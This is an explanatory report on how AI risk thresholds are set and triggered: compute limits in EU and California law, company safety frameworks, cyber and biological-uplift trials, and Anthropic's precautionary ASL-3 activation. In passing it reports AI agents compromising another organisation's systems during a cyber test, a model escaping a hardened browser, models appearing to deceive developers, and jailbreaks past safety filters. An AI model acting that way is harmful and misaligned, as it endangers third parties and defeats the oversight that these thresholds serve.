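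Heim and Koessler answer that larger models benefit from these improvements too, so the ranking of models should stay much the same. They suggest setting the threshold with improved models in mind and perhaps adding a tenfold safety buffer. Their answer helps with ranking, but dangerous ability may depend on a model's absolute performance and on how much a user is willing to spend on running it, which the developer cannot know when it files its estimate.

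Dean Ball's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, published in Hyperdimensional, used OpenAI's o1 models, released in 2024, as an example. OpenAI had taught them to reason before answering through reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward. Ball thought SB 1047, a California bill meant for the next generation of leading systems, would not have covered either of the first two o1 models. The governor vetoed the bill that year. The Transformer article suggested counting reinforcement learning, and possibly run-time computation, toward compute thresholds. EU law already counts reinforcement learning.

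**Training spread over sites.** A company can divide one training run among several data centres. This does not change the model's total compute, so the duties under the EU and state laws stay the same, but it could make the total harder for outsiders to check. Ball's main concern was proposals to make data centres verify customers who bought enough compute for a large model. A customer could stay below the limit at each site by splitting the run. Transformer replied that few companies would spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a model and then lie to the government about it. That is probably true of the leading companies, but as better algorithms make a given capability cheaper, more people could afford to hide a dangerous run.

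### Moving, relative and combined lines

One fix is to adjust the threshold as technology changes, but there are good reasons both to lower it and to raise it. Better algorithms are a reason to lower it, because the same capability then needs less compute. If models just above the threshold prove safe, that is a reason to raise it. Another is that cheaper chips bring more small companies over a fixed threshold.

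If the EU lowered its threshold to keep covering models as capable as one trained with 10^25 FLOP at the end of 2023, the new threshold would be near 6 × 10^23 FLOP. The Commission already uses 10^23 as one sign that a model is general-purpose, and Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models at that level, according to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*. A threshold only six times higher could cover many companies that nobody had meant to regulate. A regulator watching for the first appearance of a dangerous capability can raise the threshold as each generation proves safe. One that wants to follow the capability as it spreads to models trained with less compute has to lower it, so a single threshold cannot serve both purposes.

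Someone also has to change the threshold. The Commission can amend the EU threshold without a new act of parliament, but Bertuzzi reported in April 2026 that it had not committed to doing so, despite calls from experts and EU governments. California legislators removed a provision letting the state's attorney general adjust the definitions in SB 53, according to an analysis for the California Assembly. The state's Department of Technology advises on changes, but the legislature would have to pass them.

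A *relative line* adjusts automatically as models change. Hooker proposes giving extra scrutiny each year to the top 5 to 10 percent of models on an index that combines compute with other measures of risk. Regulators would have a steady number of models to examine and could build expertise. Heim and Koessler describe a simpler version, set at a tenth of the training compute of the largest model.

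If the largest training runs grow fourfold a year, today's leading model would fall below that simpler line in about 20 months. The model would be no less dangerous, and more people might be able to run it. Developers would also struggle to know in advance whether they were covered, since the line would depend on rivals' training runs, which may be secret.

The EU's legal definition of high-impact capabilities has a similar weakness. It covers capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and the European Commission says this is not a fixed level. As the most advanced models improve, the developer of an older model gains a better argument for an exception, even if the older model's abilities still worry people.

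Regulators could instead cover the top few developers as companies, including any small or distilled models they release. This would avoid much of the work of counting compute. Ball thought compute thresholds had been a reasonable way to describe the models the four largest companies would train. Covering only the top developers would miss a newcomer until it joined the leading group.

*Combined criteria* can make a rule narrower or wider, depending on whether a model must meet all of them or just one. According to an analysis for the California Assembly, SB 1047 required both 10^26 operations and a cost above $100 million. At Heim and Koessler's 2024 prices, a model would have needed about 1.4 × 10^26 operations to meet both tests. They cite research showing that the computation a dollar buys doubles about every 2.1 years, so that figure would have doubled over the same period. Algorithms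 improving at the older rate would have added a sevenfold gain. After about two years, a model could have stayed outside the bill with about 14 times the effective compute that would have brought it in at the start. The cost test would have protected small companies but let steadily more capable models through.

Rules that apply when a model meets any one of several criteria can cover models below the compute threshold. The EU's rules do this by letting the Commission designate a model for its capabilities or reach. California legislators instead narrowed SB 53 to exclude foundation models below the threshold. Heim and Koessler favour adding capability tests to identify the most capable models, and user numbers to identify the most widely used. They advise against effective compute as a legal measure for now, because researchers disagree about how to calculate it and outsiders would need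 confidential information to check it.

Catching a dangerous model below the compute threshold still depends on somebody examining it even though the threshold hasn't triggered a review. The EU's scientific panel, for example, could flag such a model. The European Commission reported that at the panel's November 2026 meeting, members were still defining their first work on evaluations, biological and cyber risks, and loss of control.

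## Dangerous capabilities and red lines as the trigger

Under their own safety policies, AI companies test models directly for dangerous abilities instead of using training compute as a proxy. To do this, they have to describe a dangerous ability in words and then decide whether a model has it.

### From threat model to safeguards

The work starts with a *threat model*, an account of how an AI model could lead to harm. For cyberattacks, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, advises companies to write scenarios that specify the attacker, the techniques and each stage of the attack. Companies then look for bottlenecks where help from AI would matter most.

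Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI closely tracks a capability only if it could plausibly lead to severe harm, meaning death or grave injury to thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI must also be able to measure the capability, and the harm must be one that older tools could not already cause and that is either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion in 2025 because it did not meet these criteria, which resemble Karnofsky's.

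The next step is to define a level of capability. OpenAI uses two. A model at the *High* level would significantly add to existing risks of severe harm and needs safeguards before release. A model at the *Critical* level could create an unprecedented kind of threat and needs safeguards even during development. In its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Google traces the main routes to severe harm and identifies the smallest set of abilities a model would need to cause it. Google calls this a critical capability level.

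Anthropic lists four thresholds: help with known chemical or biological weapons, help with new ones, sabotage by misaligned AI systems, and automated research. The sabotage threshold applies to systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets. A model could therefore cross it because a company gave it more access, even if its abilities stayed the same. Testing the model alone would not detect this.

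OpenAI runs automated tests on a model before release and decides in advance which scores suggest that it may have reached a threshold. It can follow these tests with "deep dives", such as laboratory studies or attempts by experts to misuse the model. It treats any single round of results as a lower bound on the model's capabilities, since people may later find better ways to use the model.

Google sets "alert thresholds" meant to flag a model before it could reach the critical level between assessments. Gemini 2.5 Pro passed the one for cyberattacks in spring 2025 (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025, *How to Say No to the Next AI Release*). Google said that a revised version might reach the critical level within months, and it sped up work on safeguards. Under the current policy, an alert leads to a closer assessment. If Google then finds that the risk is acceptable and the model is still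 far from the critical level, it may move the alert threshold. That is reasonable after a false alarm, but outsiders would struggle to tell whether Google had moved the threshold to make it more accurate or just to avoid further alerts.

At all three companies, people make the decision, informed by test scores. At OpenAI, a group of senior staff reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, which leadership can reject. Anthropic's chief executive and its responsible scaling officer decide together. Google says only that "the appropriate governance function" must approve.

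If a model crosses the threshold, the company has to show that its safeguards are good enough. OpenAI matches each route to harm with safeguards and a way to measure how well they work. Google requires a *safety case*, a structured argument with evidence that the remaining risk is acceptable. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticises OpenAI for not stating how sure it must be that safeguards work, which leaves the commitment fairly weak.

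OpenAI's Astra model went through the whole procedure in about four weeks. On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra was at the Critical level for cyberattacks. By September 1, it had concluded that Astra was at that level. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the model got a perfect score on a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built another test from 20 newer ones, and the model found and used two previously unknown flaws while taking it. In expert-led assessments, it also broke out of a hardened browser and gained full control of a hardened operating system.

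OpenAI's rule for the Critical level was to halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards. In August it paused the internal work on Astra that did not meet its new security requirements. It released the model on September 3, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), and at first limited the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers. Whether a partial pause satisfied the rule depends on when the safeguards counted as specified, which OpenAI itself decided. The company had also expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on August 18 that OpenAI was still updating it.

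OpenAI had released its first model treated as High for cyberattacks only that February, so the High level gave about six months' warning of the Critical level.

### One domain, many lines

Companies describe dangerous cyber abilities in very different terms. The Amazon and Magic entries below come from a comparison in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026).

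| Company | What a model must do to cross the line |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | No cyber threshold |
| Google | Help with high-impact attacks enough to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale" |
| OpenAI (High) | Automate whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or automate finding and exploiting useful flaws |
| OpenAI (Critical) | Find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or carry out novel attacks on such targets from a general goal |
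| Amazon | Enable a moderately skilled person to find valuable new flaws and automate attacks on them, beyond what other public research or tools allow |
| Magic | Among other conditions, cut an expert attacker's cost of finding new flaws or breaking critical infrastructure at least tenfold |

Google's threshold depends on harm in the world, while OpenAI's depends on what the model can do. If a model automated the discovery of flaws but defenders used similar tools to fix them first, the model would still reach OpenAI's High level but might never reach Google's threshold. Until 2026, Anthropic's policy mentioned sophisticated cyberattacks but left the threshold undecided. The company then dropped the category, though it still tests for these abilities.

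Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, found that Google's threshold and OpenAI's High level describe roughly the same harm, so a common version is feasible. OpenAI's Critical level has no counterpart at the other two companies. Anterola and colleagues propose a minimum threshold for every company, measured in a shared way that outside auditors could check. Companies could still set stricter thresholds.

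For cyberattacks, their common unit is expected harm. They calculate it for each type of attack:

expected annual harm = attempts × chance of success × harm per success

Suppose criminals make 1,000 attempts a year, succeed 5 percent of the time and cause $2 million in damage with each success. The expected harm is $100 million a year. If a model doubled both the number of attempts and the success rate, expected harm would rise to $400 million, so the model would add $300 million. If limiting access to vetted users cut the added harm to a fifth, the model would add $60 million.

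An attack usually has several stages, all of which must succeed. If each of five stages succeeds 80 percent of the time, the whole attack succeeds about 33 percent of the time. If a model raised each stage's success rate to 90 percent, the whole attack would succeed about 59 percent of the time. Modest gains on tests of separate skills can therefore produce a large increase in danger.

The method makes its assumptions visible, but they are still very uncertain. Anterola and colleagues start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Losses reported to the FBI in 2024 were only $16.6 billion. A model that raised losses by 1 percent would add $5 billion a year on the global estimate and $166 million on the FBI's figure. The authors chose illustrative values for the success rates and the effects of restricting access.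 They found too little evidence to propose a number for biological weapons, and they would set the line for automated research by the observed rate of AI progress.

Many company policies share the same basic parts. Anterola and colleagues cite a 2025 count by METR, which found capability thresholds in 9 of 12 company policies. Nine policies had conditions for halting deployment and eight for halting development, so at least one covered deployment but not development.

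A count like this doesn't show how firm the conditions are. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria covered how companies identify, analyse and reduce risks, and how they govern that process. Anthropic scored highest at 34 percent, Cohere lowest at 8 percent, and the median was 18 percent. A company that combined the best practices from all twelve frameworks would have scored 54 percent.

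The grades measure written commitments, not how safely a company behaves, and the scoring involved judgement. Anthropic and Google have since rewritten their policies. Every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would tolerate, which is probably the most relevant result for triggers. Many thresholds relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. This vagueness also matters in law, because California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a company violates its own framework, and Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what counts as a violation.

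### The baseline problem

If the baseline for uplift includes AI models already available, the accepted level of danger can rise gradually without any single model failing the test.

Suppose a novice has a 1 percent chance of making a weapon without AI, and a company accepts any model that adds less than 3 percentage points. Each new model adds 2 points to what earlier models made possible. Every model passes if the company compares it with earlier models, even though the novice's chance reaches 11 percent after five models. If the company instead used a world without AI as the baseline, the second model would fail, because the novice's chance would have risen by 4 points.

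Some companies fix the baseline for this reason. Google compares its models with a world without generative AI. OpenAI uses the tools available in 2021 for its High threshold on biological and chemical weapons. Anthropic gives the best AI models of 2023 as an example of a baseline for help with new biological and chemical weapons, which excludes any danger those models had already added. Amazon compares its models with other public tools but sets no date, so the comparison can become more permissive as those tools improve.

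After a model has crossed the threshold, a developer may again judge its risk against a moving baseline of other companies' models. When Google decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, it may consider whether other public models are equally capable and have weaker safeguards. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one. OpenAI's framework allows it to relax its safeguards in that situation, but only if doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. OpenAI must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

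This reasoning makes sense for a single release, since withholding a model prevents little harm if attackers can freely use an equally good one. But when several companies reason this way, each can point to the others to justify its own release while the total risk keeps rising. Stelling and colleagues warn that measuring risk relative to competitors could weaken standards collectively. OpenAI's promise to stay ahead of the rival slows this down, but if the rival is very careless, OpenAI can keep that promise and still have low standards.

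A fixed baseline also has problems. Volunteers who work as people did before AI become harder to find, and eventually every leading model may exceed the threshold, so it no longer helps anyone choose between them. It seems best to report both the total risk and the risk a new model adds. Anthropic's current policy comes close to this. The company has promised to acknowledge when a model poses significant absolute risk, even if it adds little to the risk from competitors' models. If the comparison with competitors plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the risk report.

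### How Anthropic's lines moved

Thresholds have also changed as companies used them. When Anthropic turned its threshold for autonomous replication into a checkpoint in October 2024, it said the original had partly been a placeholder while it developed a better sense of the threats. If a model reached the checkpoint, Anthropic would speed up work on stronger safeguards but would not automatically have to apply them.

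In the same revision, Anthropic replaced preset tests with a requirement that it show a model was far enough from each threshold. Preset tests could miss new risks or be too cautious, and the best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one in advance. The new rule put the burden of proof on the company, but it also removed the score that an outsider could have cited as evidence that a model had failed.

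In March 2025 the company dropped its promise to define tests for each safety level before its models reached the one below. It wrote that capability thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels", and committed to reconsidering all of them whenever it upgraded its safeguards. A model might be close to the weapons threshold and far from the others, whereas the biosafety comparison had implied that it would reach several dangers at about the same time as it moved up the levels. Each danger could still arrive at an identifiable point, but there is probably no single point for the model as a whole.

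The reasons for each change are plausible, but together the changes substituted the company's own judgements for rules that outsiders could partly check. Stelling and colleagues point out that without a log of changes and reasons, outsiders can't easily tell sensible adaptation from weakening. Anthropic publishes such a log, so people can at least argue about whether its reasons were good.

### Red lines

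A red line, as an outright ban, leaves less room for this kind of revision. In March 2024, scientists from China and the West, including Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, signed a statement in Beijing proposing five red lines for AI systems. No system should:

- copy or improve itself without human approval and help
- seek undue power
- substantially help people design weapons of mass destruction
- be able to carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial losses
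- be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might cross the other lines.

The ban on deception protects the other bans, because nobody could trust a model's test results if the model could reliably hide its capabilities.

Red lines on abilities still depend on the locatability assumption, because someone has to find out that a model can do the forbidden thing, preferably before it does. The cyber red line shows how hard it can be to agree on whether a model has the ability. Jackson and colleagues describe a case from early 2025 in which a criminal with limited skills used an AI agent to extort 17 organisations in a month. In a spying campaign that Anthropic reported that November, AI carried out 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. People still directed both operations, so a defender of the models could argue that neither attack was autonomous. In 2026,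 OpenAI's agents compromised another organisation's systems while taking a cyber test, in what became known as the Hugging Face incident. Astra can attack well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance, which makes it difficult to argue that the ability is still missing. OpenAI paused some advanced training for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident, but the industry did not stop.

Red lines on uses are easier to locate than red lines on capabilities. A government can ban the delegation of nuclear launch decisions to AI without knowing how capable any model is. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, launched at the United Nations General Assembly in September 2025 with more than 200 prominent signatories, allowed for both kinds. It asked governments to agree on clear and verifiable red lines, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. As of early December 2026, governments do not appear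 to have reached such an agreement and are very unlikely to do so in the few weeks left.

Newman and colleagues suggest a middle course between company policies and a treaty. Governments, academics and civil society would help set the thresholds, with safety margins, and a proposed release could be refused. They point out that food and drug makers do not decide alone whether their products are safe.

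### Lines people would have drawn in 2020

Some people argue that companies should honour *retroactive if-then commitments*, those that cautious people would have written a few years ago. They say that in 2020 such people would have wanted to pause if an AI system appeared to deceive its developers or only pretended to share their aims. Models have since done this, or come close, and development continued. On this view, a near miss is enough to justify a pause because a system only needs to look potentially dangerous. They argue that companies should therefore pause now, until safety researchers at least agree on the right safeguards and developers have put them in place.

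Nobody can check what people would have written, and it is easy to remember only the fears that seem to have come true. Someone in 2020 might also have wanted to stop at an AI that could pass a medical exam or hold a convincing conversation. An old line can be in the wrong place, as Anthropic decided its replication threshold was.

The lines that companies actually wrote are a better test of the argument, and they partly support it. Anthropic moved its replication threshold. Google sped up its work on safeguards when Gemini passed the company's alert threshold. When Astra reached the Critical level, OpenAI paused some work and released the model within a month. None of these events led to a general halt. But an if-then commitment calls for safeguards, and for delay only if they are not ready, so continuing was not always a breach. OpenAI did strengthen its safeguards. When it tested attempts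 to trick its models into giving forbidden cyber help, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, compared with 59 percent for its predecessor.

The proposed pause would also need a way to end, but the argument includes no procedure for deciding when safety researchers, who disagree about a great deal, agree enough to lift it. Ambiguous evidence can justify a pause if it makes danger likely enough, about 9 percent in the earlier illustration. But apparent deception in a test is evidence of danger only to the extent that dangerous models show it more often than harmless ones do.

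The argument is more convincing as a warning that standards drift. People get used to behaviour that once alarmed them, much as a moving baseline comes to include the danger from earlier models. A company could guard against this by asking outsiders to write down now what would make them want it to stop, and publishing the dated list. If a model later crossed one of those lines, the company would have to explain publicly what it had since learned that made continuing acceptable.

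## Unclear crossings: the biological weapons threshold

A company can be held to a threshold, whether its own or an outsider's, only if someone can tell when a model has crossed it. Anthropic could not tell whether a model had crossed its biological weapons threshold, and a year and a half of further research has not settled the question.

### The activation in May 2025

In February 2025 Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 3.7 under its ordinary ASL-2 safeguards because it considered the model far enough below the threshold. But the model had improved on some tests related to biological weapons, and the company expected later models to come close to the threshold. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company decided after that launch to put its next leading model under ASL-3, even if it had not yet established that the model needed those safeguards.

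That model was Claude Opus 4, which came out in May. Anthropic said it had not determined whether Opus 4 required ASL-3, and that it might remove the extra safeguards if the model turned out to be below the threshold. Its policy required those safeguards in cases of doubt, so the company never had to show that Opus 4 was dangerous.

Anthropic's report on Opus 4 distinguishes *rule-out* tests, which can show that a model is below a threshold if it does badly enough, from *rule-in* tests, which can show that a model is above it. Rule-in tests are much harder to run because they typically involve human participants. Anthropic relied mostly on rule-out tests, and Opus 4 did too well on them for the company to rule out that it had crossed the threshold.

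| Test | Anthropic's line | Result for Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Planning trial with human participants | Uplift up to 2.8-fold is acceptable; 5-fold or more adds significant risk | 2.53-fold |
| Two long virology tasks, with five attempts allowed | Below 50% rules the danger out; above 80% points to ASL-3 | 83% and 72% |
| Virology questions with images | Experts' average of 22.1% | Above the line, as Sonnet 3.7 already was |
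| Three days of questioning by biosecurity specialists | No fixed line | Substantially more risk at some stages, but errors that would have stopped many attackers |

In the planning trial, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25 percent on average, while those who also had Opus 4, with its safeguards removed, scored 63 percent. Every plan still contained critical failures.

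The uplift was just inside the acceptable range, but Anthropic gave each average a margin of 13 points. At the extremes of those margins, the uplift could be as low as 1.3-fold (50 ÷ 38) or as high as 6.3-fold (76 ÷ 12). This crude range is probably wider than the data justify, but it includes both of the company's thresholds. The trial was also poorly suited to detecting danger. Because the control group scored 25 percent, even a perfect score would have been only a fourfold uplift, short of the fivefold threshold. Anthropic's alternative threshold, a "raw uplift" of 0.8, would also have been out of reach if it means the difference between the two scores.

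Two other companies made similar announcements that summer. In July OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent as High capability in biology and chemistry, while saying it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. It later treated GPT-5's reasoning model the same way. In August Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached its alert threshold for such weapons and that it needed more testing to assess the risk. OpenAI went further by placing its model in the dangerous category, whereas Google only raised an alarm, but both acted under uncertainty, as Anthropic had. The agreement of three companies within three months is weaker evidence of danger than three independent findings would be, because leading developers share some of their tests, including the virology questions that had already become too easy for Anthropic's models.

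### The laboratory trial

A written plan leaves out the laboratory work. In 2024 Anthropic ran a small pilot in which eight people tried basic procedures in a laboratory, some with Claude and some with only the internet. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) reports that the company saw no uplift, but that everyone did surprisingly well, which suggested that hands-on skill might be less of a barrier than many had assumed. Anthropic then co-sponsored a much larger trial.

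The research group Active Site ran a randomized trial from June to August 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues published the results in February 2026 in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience, and randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biology content.

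Participants worked alone on five tasks over 39 four-hour sessions. Three of these tasks form the core of building a virus from a known genetic sequence, and the trial used a harmless virus for them. The researchers told participants what to produce but not how.

Four people in the AI group (5.2 percent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6 percent). In the AI group, 69 percent succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55 percent in the internet group, and the AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 percent range of 0.74 to 2.62.

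The trial could easily have missed a real benefit from the models, so its result doesn't show that they were useless. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it. At the rate they saw, they had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. By the usual formula, a trial would need roughly 430 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from 5 to 10 percent.

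A November 2026 reanalysis made the result even less reassuring. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) examined notebooks and chat transcripts from one of the core tasks, which began with choosing the right pieces of DNA from a set. The original study had counted 56 people in the AI group as choosing correctly, but only 29 of them had used the right pieces and the right method in their last attempt, and the models had often given wrong advice. Twelve people succeeded, so the success rate in the lab work might have been as high as 41 percent (12 of 29) rather than the 21 percent (12 of 56) implied by the original count.

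Rodriguez and colleagues also found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes. The 29 may have been the more careful participants, in which case the others would have done worse even with good advice. Still, the finding weakens the most comforting interpretation of the trial, that novices would be held back by their lack of laboratory skill however good the models became. No comparable laboratory trial of 2026 models appears to have come out yet.

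Results from trials on paper and on screen have varied widely. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists a 2024 exercise that found no significant difference between teams with AI and teams with only the web. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5 percent to over 17 percent across a set of biology tests, but made no significant difference on a long virology task.

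Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a planning trial in which nine of ten novices using the company's Beam model scored zero, as did eight of ten using a rival model, Kimi K3. The test was so hard that it could hardly distinguish the two models, and because its baseline was another AI model, it could not show how much either one adds to what people can do without AI.

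*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) warns against comparing uplift figures from very different kinds of study. The 2.5-fold figure for Opus 4 is based on points scored on a written plan, and the 1.4-fold estimate is based on completed laboratory tasks, so the second doesn't correct the first.

### From a trial to an attack

The laboratory trial was in some ways easier than an attack would be. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory, did not have to obtain materials or avoid attention, and worked on separate, partly simplified tasks instead of carrying out one project from start to finish.

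In other ways the trial may have made AI look less useful than it would be to an attacker. Participants could not study at home, and a motivated attacker could practise for longer. Four in ten of the AI group never showed a model a picture of their work, and heavier users were no more successful at growing cells, so many may not have known how to get good help. Nobody knows how large these effects are, so it isn't clear whether the trial overstates or understates the danger on balance.

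The uplift from AI also depends on who the attacker is. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* expects lone attackers to gain mainly information and help with troubleshooting, and organised groups to gain more because they can pool skills and equipment. A state programme may get a small relative uplift that matters more in absolute terms because the programme is already capable. A trial of novices working alone provides little evidence about organised groups or state programmes.

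Experts disagree about how much protection attackers' inexperience gives. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills, and that relying on attackers to lack them is a poor security strategy.

Even a clear trial result would have to be converted into a level of risk. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters estimated that if a repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift, the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as high. This estimate is a judgement about attackers, materials and defences as well as models, so no laboratory result could confirm it.

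### Why the doubt can last for years

*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Anthropic's February 2026 announcement of its rewritten policy, gave biological risk as an example of a "zone of ambiguity". The company's models now pass most of the tests it can run quickly and easily, so it can no longer use those tests to argue that the risk is low, but passing them does not show that the risk is high.

Better evidence takes much longer to gather. The laboratory trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, according to one of its senior authors, writing for METR (2026). Companies usually have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and its planned release, and four new leading models came out during the trial. If effective compute doubles every four months, as in the slower of the earlier illustrations, it quadruples in the eight months between the trial's start and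 its publication.

The METR piece suggests running such trials about twice a year to check whether the quick tests are still informative. This would work for a model whose developer can tighten its safeguards after release, but not for one whose weights anyone can download.

Nobody could ethically run the decisive experiment, even with unlimited funding. Trials of whether AI helps expert teams design new weapons are more feasible, but such teams are hard to recruit, success is hard to define, and the research could itself be dangerous.

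A future trial could still resolve the doubt about novices. The 2025 trial established how well they do without AI, which experts had disagreed about, so a gain of, say, 15 percentage points with AI would now be much easier to interpret. A small gain would leave the doubt largely unresolved.

Nine months after the activation, and despite the laboratory trial, Anthropic still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky, who led the work on the company's new policy, concluded that it had been a mistake to imagine a single "risk line". Such a line would have to come early enough to stop companies from imposing serious risk, yet late enough for a campaign for global action to have a realistic chance. Given the consequences of each kind of error, a company might sensibly act on a 1 percent chance of danger, but few governments would restrain a whole industry on evidence that weak.

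This is a strong argument against expecting one threshold to serve both purposes, but a weaker one against using a threshold for the first purpose alone. The activation is fairly good evidence that a threshold can serve that first purpose.

### What the trigger achieved

For Opus 4, Anthropic introduced classifiers, which are separate AI models that check users' requests and the main model's answers and block help with biological weapons in real time. They are mainly meant to stop *universal jailbreaks*, which are ways of prompting that reliably get past a model's safety measures. The company also pays outsiders who find one. It put in place more than 100 security controls to protect the model's weights. One requires two people to authorise access, and another limits how fast data can leave the company's systems, which makes it harder to steal such large files unnoticed.

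Karnofsky believes that Anthropic would not have made its models this resistant to jailbreaks without something very like its policy. Researchers prioritized the classifiers largely because of the policy, and many teams with other work to do had to cooperate to run them. He is unsure whether the result was worth the effort, and he worries that the focus on securing model weights drew attention from more ordinary security. He is not a neutral source, but the sequence of events supports his main point, because Anthropic already had working classifiers when it could no longer rule out the danger.

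The policy also required a written argument that the safeguards were adequate. Anthropic published a redacted version as its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025). According to Karnofsky, when colleagues consider changing the filters, someone often points out that they will have to explain the change in the next update.

Anthropic didn't need to know exactly where Opus 4 stood relative to the threshold to do any of this. But filters can also hinder legitimate science. Anthropic cites captopril, a blood pressure drug developed by isolating toxic components of snake venom.

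The safeguards also had a serious gap. From May 2025 until April 2026, the filters did not run on about 133 million contractor chats, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic disclosed this in a risk report in August 2026. Anthropic (2026) also lists biological misuse among the kinds of activity it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, so attempts at misuse do occur.

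By late 2026, Anthropic was still using precautionary wording, saying that it "treats" Claude Mythos 5 as able to help with known weapons. It judged that the model had not crossed the threshold for new ones. Its August risk report rated the risk from both as low, with substantial uncertainty about new weapons, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). The low rating is compatible with treating the model as capable, because a risk rating can take account of safeguards and of how few people are likely to attempt an attack.

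The threshold for new weapons now seems to be heading for the same difficulty. Anthropic reworded it in May 2026 to match more closely the danger it had in mind. The company concluded that Claude Mythos 5.1 was below the threshold. MCNAIR's independent review of the public evidence found that this conclusion rested mostly on the model's poor strategic judgement and poor ideas in sessions with human testers. Those sessions are slow, and other experts might judge them differently.

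The activation did not produce public agreement that danger had arrived. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* concedes that the company's own uncertainty was a weak argument for industry-wide action. In December 2025, Brent and McKelvey argued in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* that existing models had already made an attack more likely and that flawed assessments were hiding this. After the laboratory trial came out two months later, several people lowered their estimates of the risk.

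## A crossing declared from forecasts: the automated research threshold

Anthropic treated Claude Opus 4 as if it had crossed the biological weapons threshold, though the company had never established that it had. In November 2026 Anthropic went further and declared that it had met the threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. It judged that its newest model had not reached this threshold, and based the declaration on what it expected from future models.

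### Why the speed of research has a threshold

A company that uses AI to improve AI creates a feedback loop. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) describes how a more capable model does more research work, which raises the total research effort and so produces a still more capable model. The speed-up fades if the loop is too weak, but if it is strong enough, progress keeps accelerating even with a fixed supply of chips and could lead to systems far beyond any human expert.

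Much of the danger in automated research is that it leaves less time to deal with other dangers. Even a temporary speed-up would weaken a company's other triggers, because models might reach the next threshold sooner while safeguards took as long to build as before. Doubling the rate of growth also squares the buffer a developer needs.

### How Anthropic's definition changed

In March 2025 Anthropic split its threshold for automated research into two levels. A model would reach the lower one if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher working remotely for the company. It would reach the higher one if it could speed up the growth of effective compute so much that one year brought as much growth as two average years between 2018 and 2024. Anthropic put that average at about 35-fold a year, so the higher level meant growth of roughly 1,000-fold in a year.

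The policy of February 2026 dropped the entry-level test, which Anthropic had just found hard to apply, and kept the idea of two years of progress in one. The company clarified the wording in April. In the version in force since July, which Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes at length, there are two ways to meet the threshold. One is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is a doubling in the pace of progress, under these conditions:

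- Anthropic observes or expects as much progress in one year as two years would bring at the baseline.
- The pace is double both what the company would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest sustained progress it has seen without such help.
- Automation plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or more compute.
- Continuing the trend seems likely to bring even greater acceleration.

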